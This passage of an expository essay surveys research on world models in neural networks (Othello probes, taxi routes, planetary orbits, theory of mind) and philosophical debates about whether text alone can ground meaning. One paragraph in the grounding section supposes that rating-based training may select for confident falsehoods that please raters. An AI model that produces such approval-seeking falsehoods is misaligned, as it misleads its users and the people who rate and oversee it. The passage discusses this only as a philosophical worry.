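The researchers then used probes to look for the board in the network's activations. A probe is a small, separate classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. They ran the network on many games, recorded its activations after each move, and used an ordinary program to work out whether each square was black, white or empty at that point. They trained the probes on 80% of these examples and tested them on the rest. A probe might work out part of the board itself, so they also trained probes on a network with random weights for comparison.

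Their first probes were linear, so they could only multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add the results. These probes misclassified more than 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% for the random network. A probe with an extra layer of its own misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer, against about 26% for the random network.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had failed because the network encoded whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white. Black is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no fixed set of weights can identify black discs throughout a game. When they trained linear probes on "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead, accuracy rose from about 75%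 to 99.6%.

### What an intervention shows that a probe does not

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the network may not be using it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing the block letters of a word into a pond. A sensitive enough instrument might reconstruct the word from the ripples, but that would not mean the pond represents the word.

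Researchers can test whether a network uses the information it encodes by changing that information and observing the output. Li and colleagues paused the network partway through its computation and chose one disc, such as a white disc on E6. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified the disc as black, then let the network finish. If the network used its encoded board, it should now predict the moves that would be legal with a black disc on E6. They had to repeat the edit at later layers because the next layer could restore the disc's original colour from activations they had not changed.

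They measured errors by counting the moves that the network wrongly included or left out. On 1,000 positions that can occur in real games, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position after the edit, compared with 2.68 when its predictions without the edit were judged against the altered board. On another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without. The impossible positions are the more convincing test, since they cannot have appeared in the network's training games.

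Nanda and colleagues made the same kind of edit with a single addition:

x′ = x + αp

Here x is the list of activations, p is the direction that the probe associates with, say, "mine", and α sets how far to move x along p. Changing a disc's colour this way gave 0.10 errors, and erasing a disc, which never happens in Othello, gave only 0.02.

These results satisfy the weaker sense of "world model", but it is less clear whether they satisfy the stronger one. Nanda and colleagues could also read off which discs each move had flipped, which is how the board changed from before the move to after it. But the network cannot be updating the board one move at a time because, as they point out, that would take a layer for each move, and a game can have 60 moves while the network has only eight layers. It must work out much of each position directly from the list of moves. If f has to be a step that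 the network actually carries out, the network does not have the stronger kind of model, but it might if its predictions only have to match what that step would produce.

### Places and dates in a language model

Studying a network trained only on Othello reveals little about what a model can learn from ordinary text. Li and colleagues suggested moving gradually towards natural language, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) applied new probing methods to several language models. Gurnee and Tegmark tackled the question more directly by looking for a map of the real world in Llama-2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023.

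They ran the names of nearly 40,000 places, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea", through the models and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They then trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from these activations. In the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the probe accounted for 91% of the variation in location among places left out of its training. The figure was 86% for places in the United States but only 36% for places in New York City, many of which are obscure. Probes for dates accounted for 84% of the variation in when historical figures died and 89% in when songs, films and books came out. Results improved with model size, and with depth up to about halfway through the network.

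Gurnee and Tegmark also considered a less impressive explanation, that the model might encode only which country each place is in, while the probe learns where the countries are. Such a probe would put every French town in the middle of France and still score well. To check, they trained probes with one country left out. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places that the probe put closer to its true location than it put the place itself. Chance is 0.5, and lower is better. Leaving out the country raised the average error from 0.07 to 0.16 in the largest model. The probe tended to get the direction of the missing country right but not its exact position. They took this as weak evidence for a real map, but could not rule out that the model merely sorts places into regions of various sizes.

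They also found individual neurons that tracked location or date, and changed the values of some to test whether the model relies on them. They considered the existence of these neurons strong evidence that the model uses this information, but said they had barely begun to study how.

A critic could object, correctly, that the map was already in the text. People mention nearby towns together, and earlier researchers had recovered rough positions for a few hundred cities just by counting which names occur together. But this also supports Lupyan's view that a good enough learner can extract facts about the world from language. The result supports only the weaker sense of "world model", because a map of fixed places does not require the model to predict the effect of any action.

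### Two routes to the same place

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that good predictions and good probe results can both make a model's world model look more accurate than it is. It proposes a test based on which moves are possible from each state. If two histories lead to the same state, exactly the same sequences of moves can follow. If they lead to different states, some sequence must be possible after one and impossible after the other.

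One of its examples is a simplified version of Connect-4, which can be shrunk to three columns that hold two discs each. Players drop discs into the columns until all are full, and colours don't matter, so the state is just the number of discs in each column.

- The histories "1, 2" and "2, 1" lead to the same state, with one disc in column 1 and one in column 2. The continuation "1, 3" is therefore legal after both, and "1, 1" is illegal after both because column 1 has room for only one more disc. A model that allows "1, 1" after one history and rejects it after the other has failed to recognise that they lead to the same state.
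- The histories "1" and "2" lead to different states, but every column still has room, so all next moves are legal after both. Two moves are enough to separate them, because "1, 1" is illegal after the first history and legal after the second. A model that allows the same continuations after both has confused two different states.

The second case shows why next-move accuracy can mislead. If each column had room for 1,000 discs, a program that picked columns at random would choose a legal move in more than 99% of states while encoding nothing about the board.

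Vafa and colleagues applied the test to taxi journeys in Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained separate networks, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, on shortest routes, "noisy" shortest routes and random wandering. They calculated the noisy routes after slightly changing the lengths of the streets to imitate traffic.

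All the networks did very well by ordinary standards. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were possible to drive, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of journeys that were not in its training data. A probe could usually identify the current intersection.

The researchers then introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with another legal turn that still left a route to the destination.

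| Training routes | Current intersection read by probe | Recognised same state (1 is perfect) | Distinguished different states (1 is perfect) | Valid routes, no detours | 1% chance of detour per turn | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

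The first two networks encoded where the taxi was but often did not respond correctly to that location, which is roughly the gap between the two senses of "world model". Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map that a network's routes implied, resolving doubts in the network's favour wherever they could. Even the map from the network trained on random routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional random mistakes cannot explain this map, because adding them to correct routes at the network's own error rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

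The network trained on random routes still did far better than the others. It had more examples, but that is probably not the main reason. The network trained on noisy routes had more than ten times as many examples as the one trained on shortest routes, and it did no better. Variety seems to have mattered more, because shortest routes don't show what happens after a wrong turn.

Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested Li and colleagues' Othello networks. The one trained on championship games failed to recognise most cases where different openings led to the same board. The one trained on random games, which Nanda and colleagues had edited, did well on both parts of the test and still played almost perfectly after forced detours. So in a small world with varied examples, next-token prediction can produce something that behaves much like the stronger kind of world model.

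Text written by people may resemble championship games more than random ones, because writers describe what normally happens and leave out most of what could go wrong. If so, language models would probably have more gaps in unusual situations. However, this is an inference from small networks, and text also includes fiction, accident reports and people asking for help.

The researchers also tested eight general language models on seating puzzles with three people and three chairs. Two sets of clues that leave the same arrangements possible should allow the same further statements. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer but scored 0.21 for recognising equivalent sets of clues. A version of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 had the highest recognition score, 0.53. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, before developers began releasing models trained to reason at length.

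### Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

Astronomers learned to predict the movements of the planets before anyone could explain them. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler showed that planets follow ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitational force:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that can predict orbits, as Kepler could, has also learned Newton's law of gravitation.

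Researchers trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted almost perfectly where the planets would go next. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it the correct force at 1% of the points. If the network had already learned something like Newton's law, it should have needed few examples, but its force predictions were poor.

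They repeated the test with thousands of solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the predicted forces. Each of five samples gave a different formula, and none was correct. One was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), which would make gravity strengthen and weaken repeatedly as a planet moved away from its sun. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from every sample, so the choice of examples did not cause the failure.

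A planet's mass barely affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the mass is hard to infer from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by supplying two correct force values for each solar system in the test. Because the masses stay the same within a system, the network only had to work out the effect of distance. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it also implied the wrong law.

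The experiment shows that excellent predictions are not good evidence that a network has learned the causes of what it predicts. The network may still have learned a model of where planets go, which is all its training required. Kepler had such a model without having a correct law of force.

Vafa and colleagues tested Othello networks in a similar way. They gave each board one of two labels at random, fine-tuned the networks on 100 labelled examples, and checked whether different move orders that led to the same board received the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a network of the usual language-model design scored 0.70, no better than one that had never been trained on Othello. The networks tended to confuse different boards that had the same legal moves, so they had apparently learned only as much about the board as they needed to predict moves.

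Training on Othello did help with some other new tasks. When asked which colour had more discs, the trained network was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one without that training. Training may have helped here because a single misread square hardly affects a count of discs, whereas it can turn one board into another with an unrelated label. Even the probe of Nanda and colleagues, which reads each square with 99.6% accuracy, would read all 64 correctly only about 77% of the time if its errors were independent (0.996⁶⁴ ≈ 0.77). A network can therefore encode a board well enough for many purposes without encoding it exactly.

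The same study included a small test of three general models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, along with the size of the force at 10 of them, and had to fill in the rest. The prompt did not say that the 10 values were forces. Most of the models' answers were poor, although the formulas that fitted them were simpler than those for the orbit network.

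These models had been trained on a great deal of text about physics, so the test mainly measured whether they would recognise that physics applied. It covered only five solar systems, and the models' developers have since released stronger models. It also could not show what was happening inside the models. The companies that own them do not release the weights, so Vafa and colleagues could not fine-tune them, and outside researchers cannot probe or edit such models as Li and Nanda did. This helps explain why so much of the evidence comes from small networks.

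### Rules of thumb or one coherent model

Vafa and colleagues think that their networks rely on heuristics, or rules of thumb that each work for a particular task or kind of example. They cite two 2024 studies that reached similar conclusions. One, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that an Othello network had learned a "bag of heuristics". The other, by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, said the same of language models doing arithmetic. Kisako and colleagues suggested something similar for the circuits that calculate sums.

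Nanda and colleagues found evidence that fits this view. From about the middle of an Othello game, the network often worked out the legal moves before the layer where the full board became readable. Late in the game, few squares are empty and many of those are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough, such as checking whether a square is empty and what surrounds it. But editing the encoded board still changed the predicted moves in these late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors. The network therefore seems to use both the board and some shortcuts.

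A collection of rules can also produce a world model in the weaker sense. A network might apply hundreds of local rules to work out who owns each disc, then use the result to choose its moves. The rules-of-thumb view is a stronger objection to the idea that one representation serves every task. A network with only separate rules may do well on familiar examples but fail on a new case that depends on the same facts.

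Defenders can reply that human models of the world are partial too. A commuter may know one route through a city and get lost two streets away, and most people can catch a ball but can't state the law of gravity. Millière and Buckner point out that when people make mistakes, psychologists often blame limits of memory or attention rather than a lack of the underlying ability. They suggest that some of a model's errors may be explained the same way, but warn that such explanations need independent evidence.

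That warning matters for the taxi networks. Vafa and colleagues tested one such excuse by adding random mistakes to correct routes, and the resulting map did not resemble the network's. After one wrong turn, the networks trained on efficient routes also failed far more severely than a person who knows Manhattan would. But Vafa and colleagues compared their networks with a perfect map, not with people who had learned the city from written directions alone. No person's mental map would match a perfect map either, so the size of the gap between people and these networks is unknown.

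### Models of other people's minds

Other people's beliefs and intentions are part of the world too, and a model trained on text has to infer them from what people say and do. Psychologists call this ability "theory of mind". Millière and Buckner describe an early dispute about whether language models have it. In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on stories about false beliefs. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the stories that kept the required reasoning the same, and language models did much worse. The earlier success therefore looked more like familiarity with a standard test than a general ability to keep track of beliefs.

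In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) looked for something more general, a social world model, which they define as representations of mental states that a network reuses across different tasks. They compared theory of mind with pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. In one of their theory-of-mind stories, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and goes for a run. Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out, and the model has to say where Tom will look first. A typical pragmatics problem would be to recognise "It's cold in here" as a request to close the window. Both tasks require inferring what somebody else has in mind.

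The researchers tested 48 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 22 sets of theory-of-mind problems and 16 sets of pragmatic ones. Models that did well on one kind tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.68 (1 would be a perfect match). Larger models usually do better on everything, so the correlation alone proves little. But when the researchers accounted for size and type of training, a model's theory-of-mind score predicted its pragmatic score better than its general language test scores did.

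Tsvilodub and colleagues then looked inside the models with a method that AlKhamissi and colleagues had borrowed from brain imaging, comparing stories that require theory of mind with similar stories that do not. AlKhamissi and colleagues had not found strong evidence of units specialised for theory of mind, but they had used very few stories. Tsvilodub and colleagues used many more and found causal evidence for such units. They describe the overall evidence that models share machinery between the two abilities as suggestive.

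Shared machinery is easier to explain with a social world model than with a separate set of rules for each test, but this evidence is less specific than the evidence from Othello. Two tasks could depend on the same units because both involve stories about people, even if the model does not accurately track who believes what. A closer equivalent of the Othello experiments would be to find the activations that encode Tom's belief, change them from "bowl" to "drawer", and check that the model now predicts he will open the drawer and still answers correctly about what Mia knows.

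## Whether text alone can give words their meaning

Gurnee and Tegmark had to supply real latitudes and longitudes to find the map inside Llama-2. A critic can accept their result and still ask what connects the model's activations for "Paris" to the city, other than researchers who already know where Paris is. Several philosophers and linguists argue that text alone can never provide this connection, which is called grounding.

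### Harnad's dictionary

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem, which is how the meaning of a system's symbols could be intrinsic to the system, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). He was building on John Searle's Chinese Room, a 1980 thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rule book for answering Chinese messages with other Chinese characters. The replies make sense to Chinese speakers outside, but the person in the room doesn't know what they mean.

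Harnad's own example is a learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more characters, and their definitions lead to others. The argument needs three premises:

1. The system has access only to symbols and to the way they relate to one another.
2. A symbol has meaning of its own only if something connects it to what it stands for.
3. Relations among symbols cannot provide that connection.

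*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) models a dictionary mathematically as a network in which each word depends on the words that define it. Because some definitions are circular, nobody can learn the whole dictionary from definitions alone. But someone who already knows a certain part of it, the "grounding kernel", can work out the rest. Most words therefore don't need a direct connection to the world, as long as some words have one.

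Harnad was writing about older AI programs that followed explicit rules, and he thought neural networks could help solve the problem. They could supply iconic representations, which preserve the shapes that objects project onto the senses, and categorical representations, which pick out the features that distinguish one kind of thing from another. Language models are neural networks, but one trained only on text gets no sensory input from which to form either kind. In *Language writ large* (2025), Harnad writes that such models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, or links to perception and movement. He suggests that some of their apparent depth comes from regularities in human language that appear at very large scale.

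### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, turned this into an argument about language models. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, which are what people use expressions to convey. For example, one pair consists of "Open the window!" and the speaker's wish that the listener open it. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it.

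In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself. It manages small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks about B's experiences with it, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said. Later, A is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it does not know what bears or sticks are.

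Bender and Koller use the story to argue that meaning links form to something outside language, that language models are trained only on form, and that form alone carries too little information for a learner to work out the link. In their view, more text would not help, because the missing information is of a different kind. They also predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sensitive enough test, because people keep finding new things to talk about.

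Later models have undercut that prediction. GPT-2, the model they tried, answered the plea about the bear with "You're not going to get away with this!" But by 2023, as Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) pointed out in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, language models often gave plausible answers to questions like how to build a coconut catapult. The claim about meaning could still be true, but the argument for it now has to depend on things the octopus could not do at all, such as picking out a coconut from a row of objects, rather than on the octopus failing in conversation.

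Bender and Koller also argue from how children learn. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and infants learned Mandarin speech sounds from a person in the room but not from a recording. They conclude that nobody should expect machines to learn meaning from form either. This argument is weaker than the octopus argument, because a method that fails for a child might work for a learner with vastly more text. van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, note that models have this advantage but lack senses, movement and feedback from caretakers, and say it is not obvious how to weigh the advantage against what is missing.

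Specialists were divided even before ChatGPT. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of natural language processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the premise that words get their meaning from the things they refer to. "Justice" has no object to point at, and "aphid-sized accordion" makes sense although no such thing exists. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see, or exist only online, and people would still recognise it as a stamp by its role in paying for a letter's delivery. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts. Reference is one part of a concept's role, important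 for some words and irrelevant for others.

If meaning consists of relations, a model might learn much of it from text, since people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produced them. But a network can fail to recover a cause even when its data contain traces of it, as happened with the orbit network that never learned Newton's law. Piantadosi and Hill would agree that whether a model has learned meanings from text has to be checked, because they say that its meanings can be determined only from its internal states, not from its training data or design.

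Their examples count against the idea that every word needs an object, but less against Bender and Koller, whose definition allows intents about abstract things such as bank accounts. Coelho Mollo and Millière object instead that indefinitely many networks of concepts could be equally coherent. Suppose someone swapped "left" and "right" everywhere in a model's knowledge of space, along with every word that depends on them. All the relations would stay the same, yet every statement about left and right would be wrong. Relations alone therefore can't determine which side is which, so something outside the network has to.

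### Reference inherited from other people

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that a word's link to the world outside the text need not be the speaker's own experience. In their example, ants leave tracks in the sand that happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", but the ants have said nothing. Luke, a student who has read one inaccurate sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, texts the same words to a friend. He has said something false about Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved that. Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano even though his only substantial belief about the man is wrong and is true of Gödel instead.

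Luke's word refers to Peano because a chain of people using the name leads back to Peano himself. The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed this view of reference, called externalism. In one of Putnam's examples, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms with the word "elm", partly by relying on people who can tell them apart.

Mandelkern and Linzen therefore deny that a model's training data are mere form. The text consists of words with histories, and those histories may give the model's own words their reference, even if the model has no access to the histories. They don't claim to have proved this. For its words to refer, a model would have to belong to the community that uses them, and perhaps to intend, in some minimal way, to use them as that community does. They leave open whether a model can have such an intention, but warn against asking more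 of models than of young children, who refer to things without any theory of reference.

They also imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns English entirely through a text screen. They expect most people to accept that Izzy can refer to Peano, or ask somebody to let him out. Izzy's position is close to a language model's, but people may accept this because he has a human brain, a body and a wish to leave.

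Even if this reply is right, a model's ability to refer is little evidence of intelligence, because Luke can refer to something while knowing almost nothing about it. The octopus's word "coconut" might refer to coconuts even though the octopus couldn't find one. Mandelkern and Linzen say they are asking whether words have a link to the world, whereas Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn that link.

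### States that can be wrong about the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière consider the model's internal states as well as its words. They first reject Harnad's solution, because linking the word "dog" to a stored image of a dog connects one representation to another and does not explain what makes the image about dogs. To show this, they imagine a network trained to predict the next few seconds of recordings from an implant that captures everything a person sees, feels and does. The network would have richer links between words and sensations than any chatbot, but it would still have learned from other people's records, without ever dealing with the world itself. They conclude that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding.

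On one account, for an internal state to be about something, it must carry information about that thing and have a history that gives it the function of doing so. Smoke carries information about fire, but it doesn't have that function, so it can't misrepresent fire. Evolution selected some neurons in the visual cortex for detecting edges, so when one of them fires and there is no edge, it misrepresents what is there.

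Language models meet the condition about information indirectly, through the people who wrote the text. Similarly, most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told them about it. The function is harder to find, because next-token prediction is judged only against text. If a web page claims the moon landing was faked, a model that predicts this claim succeeds. But developers also train chatbots on human ratings, and raters often have to favour true answers. A false statement then counts as a failure because it doesn't match the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this training gives the model the function of producing true statements, and so makes it capable of the kind of error that meaning requires. They add that this does not show that the model understands anything.

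A weak point is that raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If confident falsehoods please them, training may select for pleasing them, and it becomes unclear whether the model's function is to produce true statements or to win approval. In response to a related worry, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a state can be about something even if it is often inaccurate. Prey animals often mistake harmless things for predators, and their fear is still about predators. This is a good answer if the function is already known, but the model's function is in dispute.

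They are also close to Bender and Koller on this point, because Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict text, which excludes a chatbot trained on ratings. Bender and Koller also allow that a system could learn some meaning if its data included more than form.

### Colour and direction

Ellie Pavlick argues in *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) that researchers should look for measurable differences between the concepts of text-only systems and those of grounded ones. If there are none, she sees little reason to think grounding matters for the question at hand.

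Colour is an obvious test case, since text contains colour words but no colours. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared language models' internal representations of colour words with CIELAB, a colour space in which distances reflect how different colours look to people. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that the two had a similar structure. This is possible because people tend to use the words for similar colours in similar contexts, so "red" appears near "orange" more often than near "green".

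In 2022, Roma Patel and Pavlick tested whether a model could connect such a structure to something new. They drew small grid worlds out of text characters, with the position of one character illustrating a word such as "left" or "north". After a few examples, GPT-3 could apply related words it had not seen illustrated, in grids it had not seen, even when the researchers rotated the worlds, but smaller models could not. GPT-3 also did well at a similar task in which it saw a few colour names paired with the numbers computers use for them, such as 255, 0, 0 for red, and had to give the numbers for other colours.

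These results fit the idea of a grounding kernel, because a few examples gave GPT-3 enough fixed points to place many other words. GPT-3 needed those examples, which also shows what text had left out. A strict critic could object that the examples were text too. The model learned to match "cyan" to three numbers, but nothing in the experiment connected the word or the numbers to light.

### Where models and people differ

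Words for colour and direction have an unusually neat structure compared with most words. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and language models rated about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, one with 829 raters and the other with 3,500. They covered sensory features (such as how strongly people experience a thing by sight or smell), motor features (such as how much it involves the hands or feet) and features that depend on neither, such as how pleasant it is.

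Models matched people most closely on features unrelated to the senses or movement, less closely on sensory features and least closely on motor ones. Models also trained on images matched people better on visual features. These models may differ from text-only ones in other ways, including size, but a generally better model should have improved on every kind of feature. The result therefore suggests that images supplied something the text lacked.

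*The body in language, the language beyond the body* (Arbib and Cuccio, 2026) gives a reason to expect this order. It rejects the yes-or-no question of whether language is embodied and treats embodiment as a matter of degree. The literal sense of "grasp" depends directly on having hands. A child first knows "milk" as something to drink, and later learns through language that it comes from mammals. "Justice" depends mostly on stories, arguments and institutions. A learner with only text should therefore do worst on words like "grasp" and best on words like "justice".

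In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study by Xu and colleagues, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) likewise say that people acquire concepts both from their senses and from language alone. Both views imply that text leaves out some meaning, but neither supports the claim that it yields none.

However, a model whose ratings differ from people's may not always lack the relevant knowledge. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* explains that researchers in such studies typically give a model the same instructions as human raters and ask for a number, say from 0 to 5. It cites a later study in which fine-tuning models on some of the human ratings considerably improved their answers. The extra training gave the models no senses, so they may already have had some of the relevant information without using it, or they may have learned how people tend to use the scale.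 Xu and colleagues published in June 2025, so their results don't cover models released since then.

### What blind people know about colour

Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)* presents the argument from embodiment, which is that if understanding language requires people to simulate sensations and movements, then a text-only model cannot understand it as people do. People born blind provide a test of the premise about simulation, because they learn colour words without ever seeing a colour.

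In 2021 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues compared what blind and sighted adults know about colour. Blind participants were less likely to name yellow as the colour of a banana, but they reasoned about colour in much the same way as sighted participants. Both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to share a colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. Both also extended this reasoning to objects the researchers had invented. The gaps in the blind participants' knowledge were mostly arbitrary facts, and they had a good grasp of why things have the colours they do.

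Few people would say that "red" is meaningless to a blind speaker, so a word can have meaning for someone who has never perceived what it names. This counts against any argument that requires direct experience for each word, but it doesn't show that a speaker could do without experience altogether. A blind person learns "hot", "round" and "heavy" by touch, and talks with people who share the same surroundings. In terms of the dictionary, such a person has a large grounding kernel and can use it to learn colour words, whereas a text-only model starts with no kernel. Blind people's knowledge of colour is therefore good evidence about how much language can add to a mind that already has some contact with the world, but weaker evidence about a system that has none.

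### When a model sees the results of its outputs

Bender and Koller used a second thought experiment to separate meaning from the practical reasoning that a bear attack requires. They imagined a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, but on none of the programs' inputs or outputs. They defined a program's meaning as the way it turns inputs into outputs, and argued that the model would have no way to learn how to run a program.

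Colleagues objected that real code includes unit tests, which specify what a program should produce for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. They called this partial grounding.

Reinforcement learning on code goes further, because the model's score depends on whether the program it writes passes the tests. By Bender and Koller's own standard, such a system can learn at least some of what code means. This training also fits Coelho Mollo and Millière's account better than training on human ratings does, since a program that crashes gets a low score no matter what anyone believes about it.

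Tool use without further training changes less. An agent that reads an error message and corrects its code has responded to a real event, but its weights stay the same. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that learning within the context window can give a model's states a function related to the world, though only a temporary one. The kind of tool also matters, because a web search returns more text that people wrote, while a test run returns a result that no one wrote in advance.

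Searle had already objected to additions of this kind. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) reports his view that cameras and microphones would bring the room "just more Chinese", because their signals would reach the person inside as further meaningless symbols. The same objection applies to an error message, but it also applies to a brain, whose neurons receive only electrical and chemical signals from one another. If brains nevertheless work with meanings, the meaning must come from how the whole system connects to its surroundings, and a model in a loop with a computer has some connections of that sort.

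Those connections are narrow. Passing and failing tests can connect the word "sort" to what happens when a computer sorts a list, but they don't do anything similar for "heavy" or "grasp". Those words belong to the sensory and motor side of language, where Xu and colleagues found the poorest match between models and people.

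## Language systems and vision systems compared

The forum user whom Soundwave quoted thought of deep-learning models as organs or brain lobes rather than complete minds. On that view, a language model and a vision model are different organs, and each lacks what the other supplies. Comparing them is a way to test the speech-centre claim. If text leaves out most knowledge of the physical world, systems that learn from images or video should have abilities that text-trained systems lack, and connecting the two should close some of the gap.

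### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could already match adults at draughts and on some intelligence tests, while nobody could build a machine that saw and moved as well as a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined these skills so far that people don't notice the effort they take. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and it seems hard partly because people are not very good at it.

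Chatbots can pass law exams while robots struggle to clear a table, which fits Moravec's paradox. But the paradox is a loose generalisation. People remember the tasks that surprise them and forget those that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both. Machines have also overtaken people at some perceptual tasks. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports one such case from tests of 19 models in June and July 2026, although the young adults were still better at judging how confident to be in their answers.

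### Why text suggests a mind and pictures do not

Programs that generate images from descriptions, such as DALL·E and Stable Diffusion, reached the public before ChatGPT did, but few people suspected that they were thinking. In his 2023 essay *Beyond Broca*, Chris von Csefalvay finds this odd, because producing a realistic picture means choosing among far more possibilities than writing a paragraph does, and people regard art as deeply human. He suggests that we treat a system according to how it talks to us. A program that predicts a drug's effects from its molecular structure does something much more impressive than Siri does, but it doesn't talk to us.

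Von Csefalvay thinks the public is partly right to see fluent language as a sign of intelligence. He argues that human intelligence largely depends on language, which he calls its operating system. As evidence, he says that language disorders are extremely rare in people whose intellect is otherwise normal. The aphasia cases count against that, although those patients had grown up with language.

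Chatbots may also seem more like minds than image systems do simply because they respond to what the user has just written and can answer follow-up questions, which a picture can't do. Even Eliza gave people the impression of a mind, so the lack of that impression is poor evidence about what an image system has learned.

### Bytes of text and bytes through the eyes

LeCun has tried to put a number on what text leaves out. In a widely shared post of March 2024, he compared the training text of a large language model with what reaches a child's brain through the eyes in four years:

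Text: 10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

Vision: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

A person reading twelve hours a day would need about 100,000 years to read that much text, but the four-year-old has taken in more than 50 times as many bytes. LeCun concluded that machines will never reach human-level intelligence without learning from high-bandwidth senses such as vision.

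The ratio depends heavily on the assumptions. In later talks, LeCun put the rate at about one byte per second for each nerve fibre and the text at about 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each. This makes the totals nearly equal, at 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes for the child and 9 × 10¹³ for the model. The lower rate is probably closer to the truth, because Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human eye sends about 10 million bits per second, or a little over one byte per second for each fibre. It is still striking that a child receives as much data in four years as the model's entire training text contains, but the comparison no longer shows that the text is small.

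One common reply is that visual data are highly redundant. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives millions of bytes and learns almost nothing, while a sentence can convey a fact that took somebody years to discover. LeCun accepts this but argues that learning requires redundancy, because a system can predict part of its input from the rest only if the parts are related. Redundancy does make learning possible, but once a child has learned that walls stay where they are, looking at one for another hour teaches them little. The number of bytes is therefore a poor measure of how much there is to learn.

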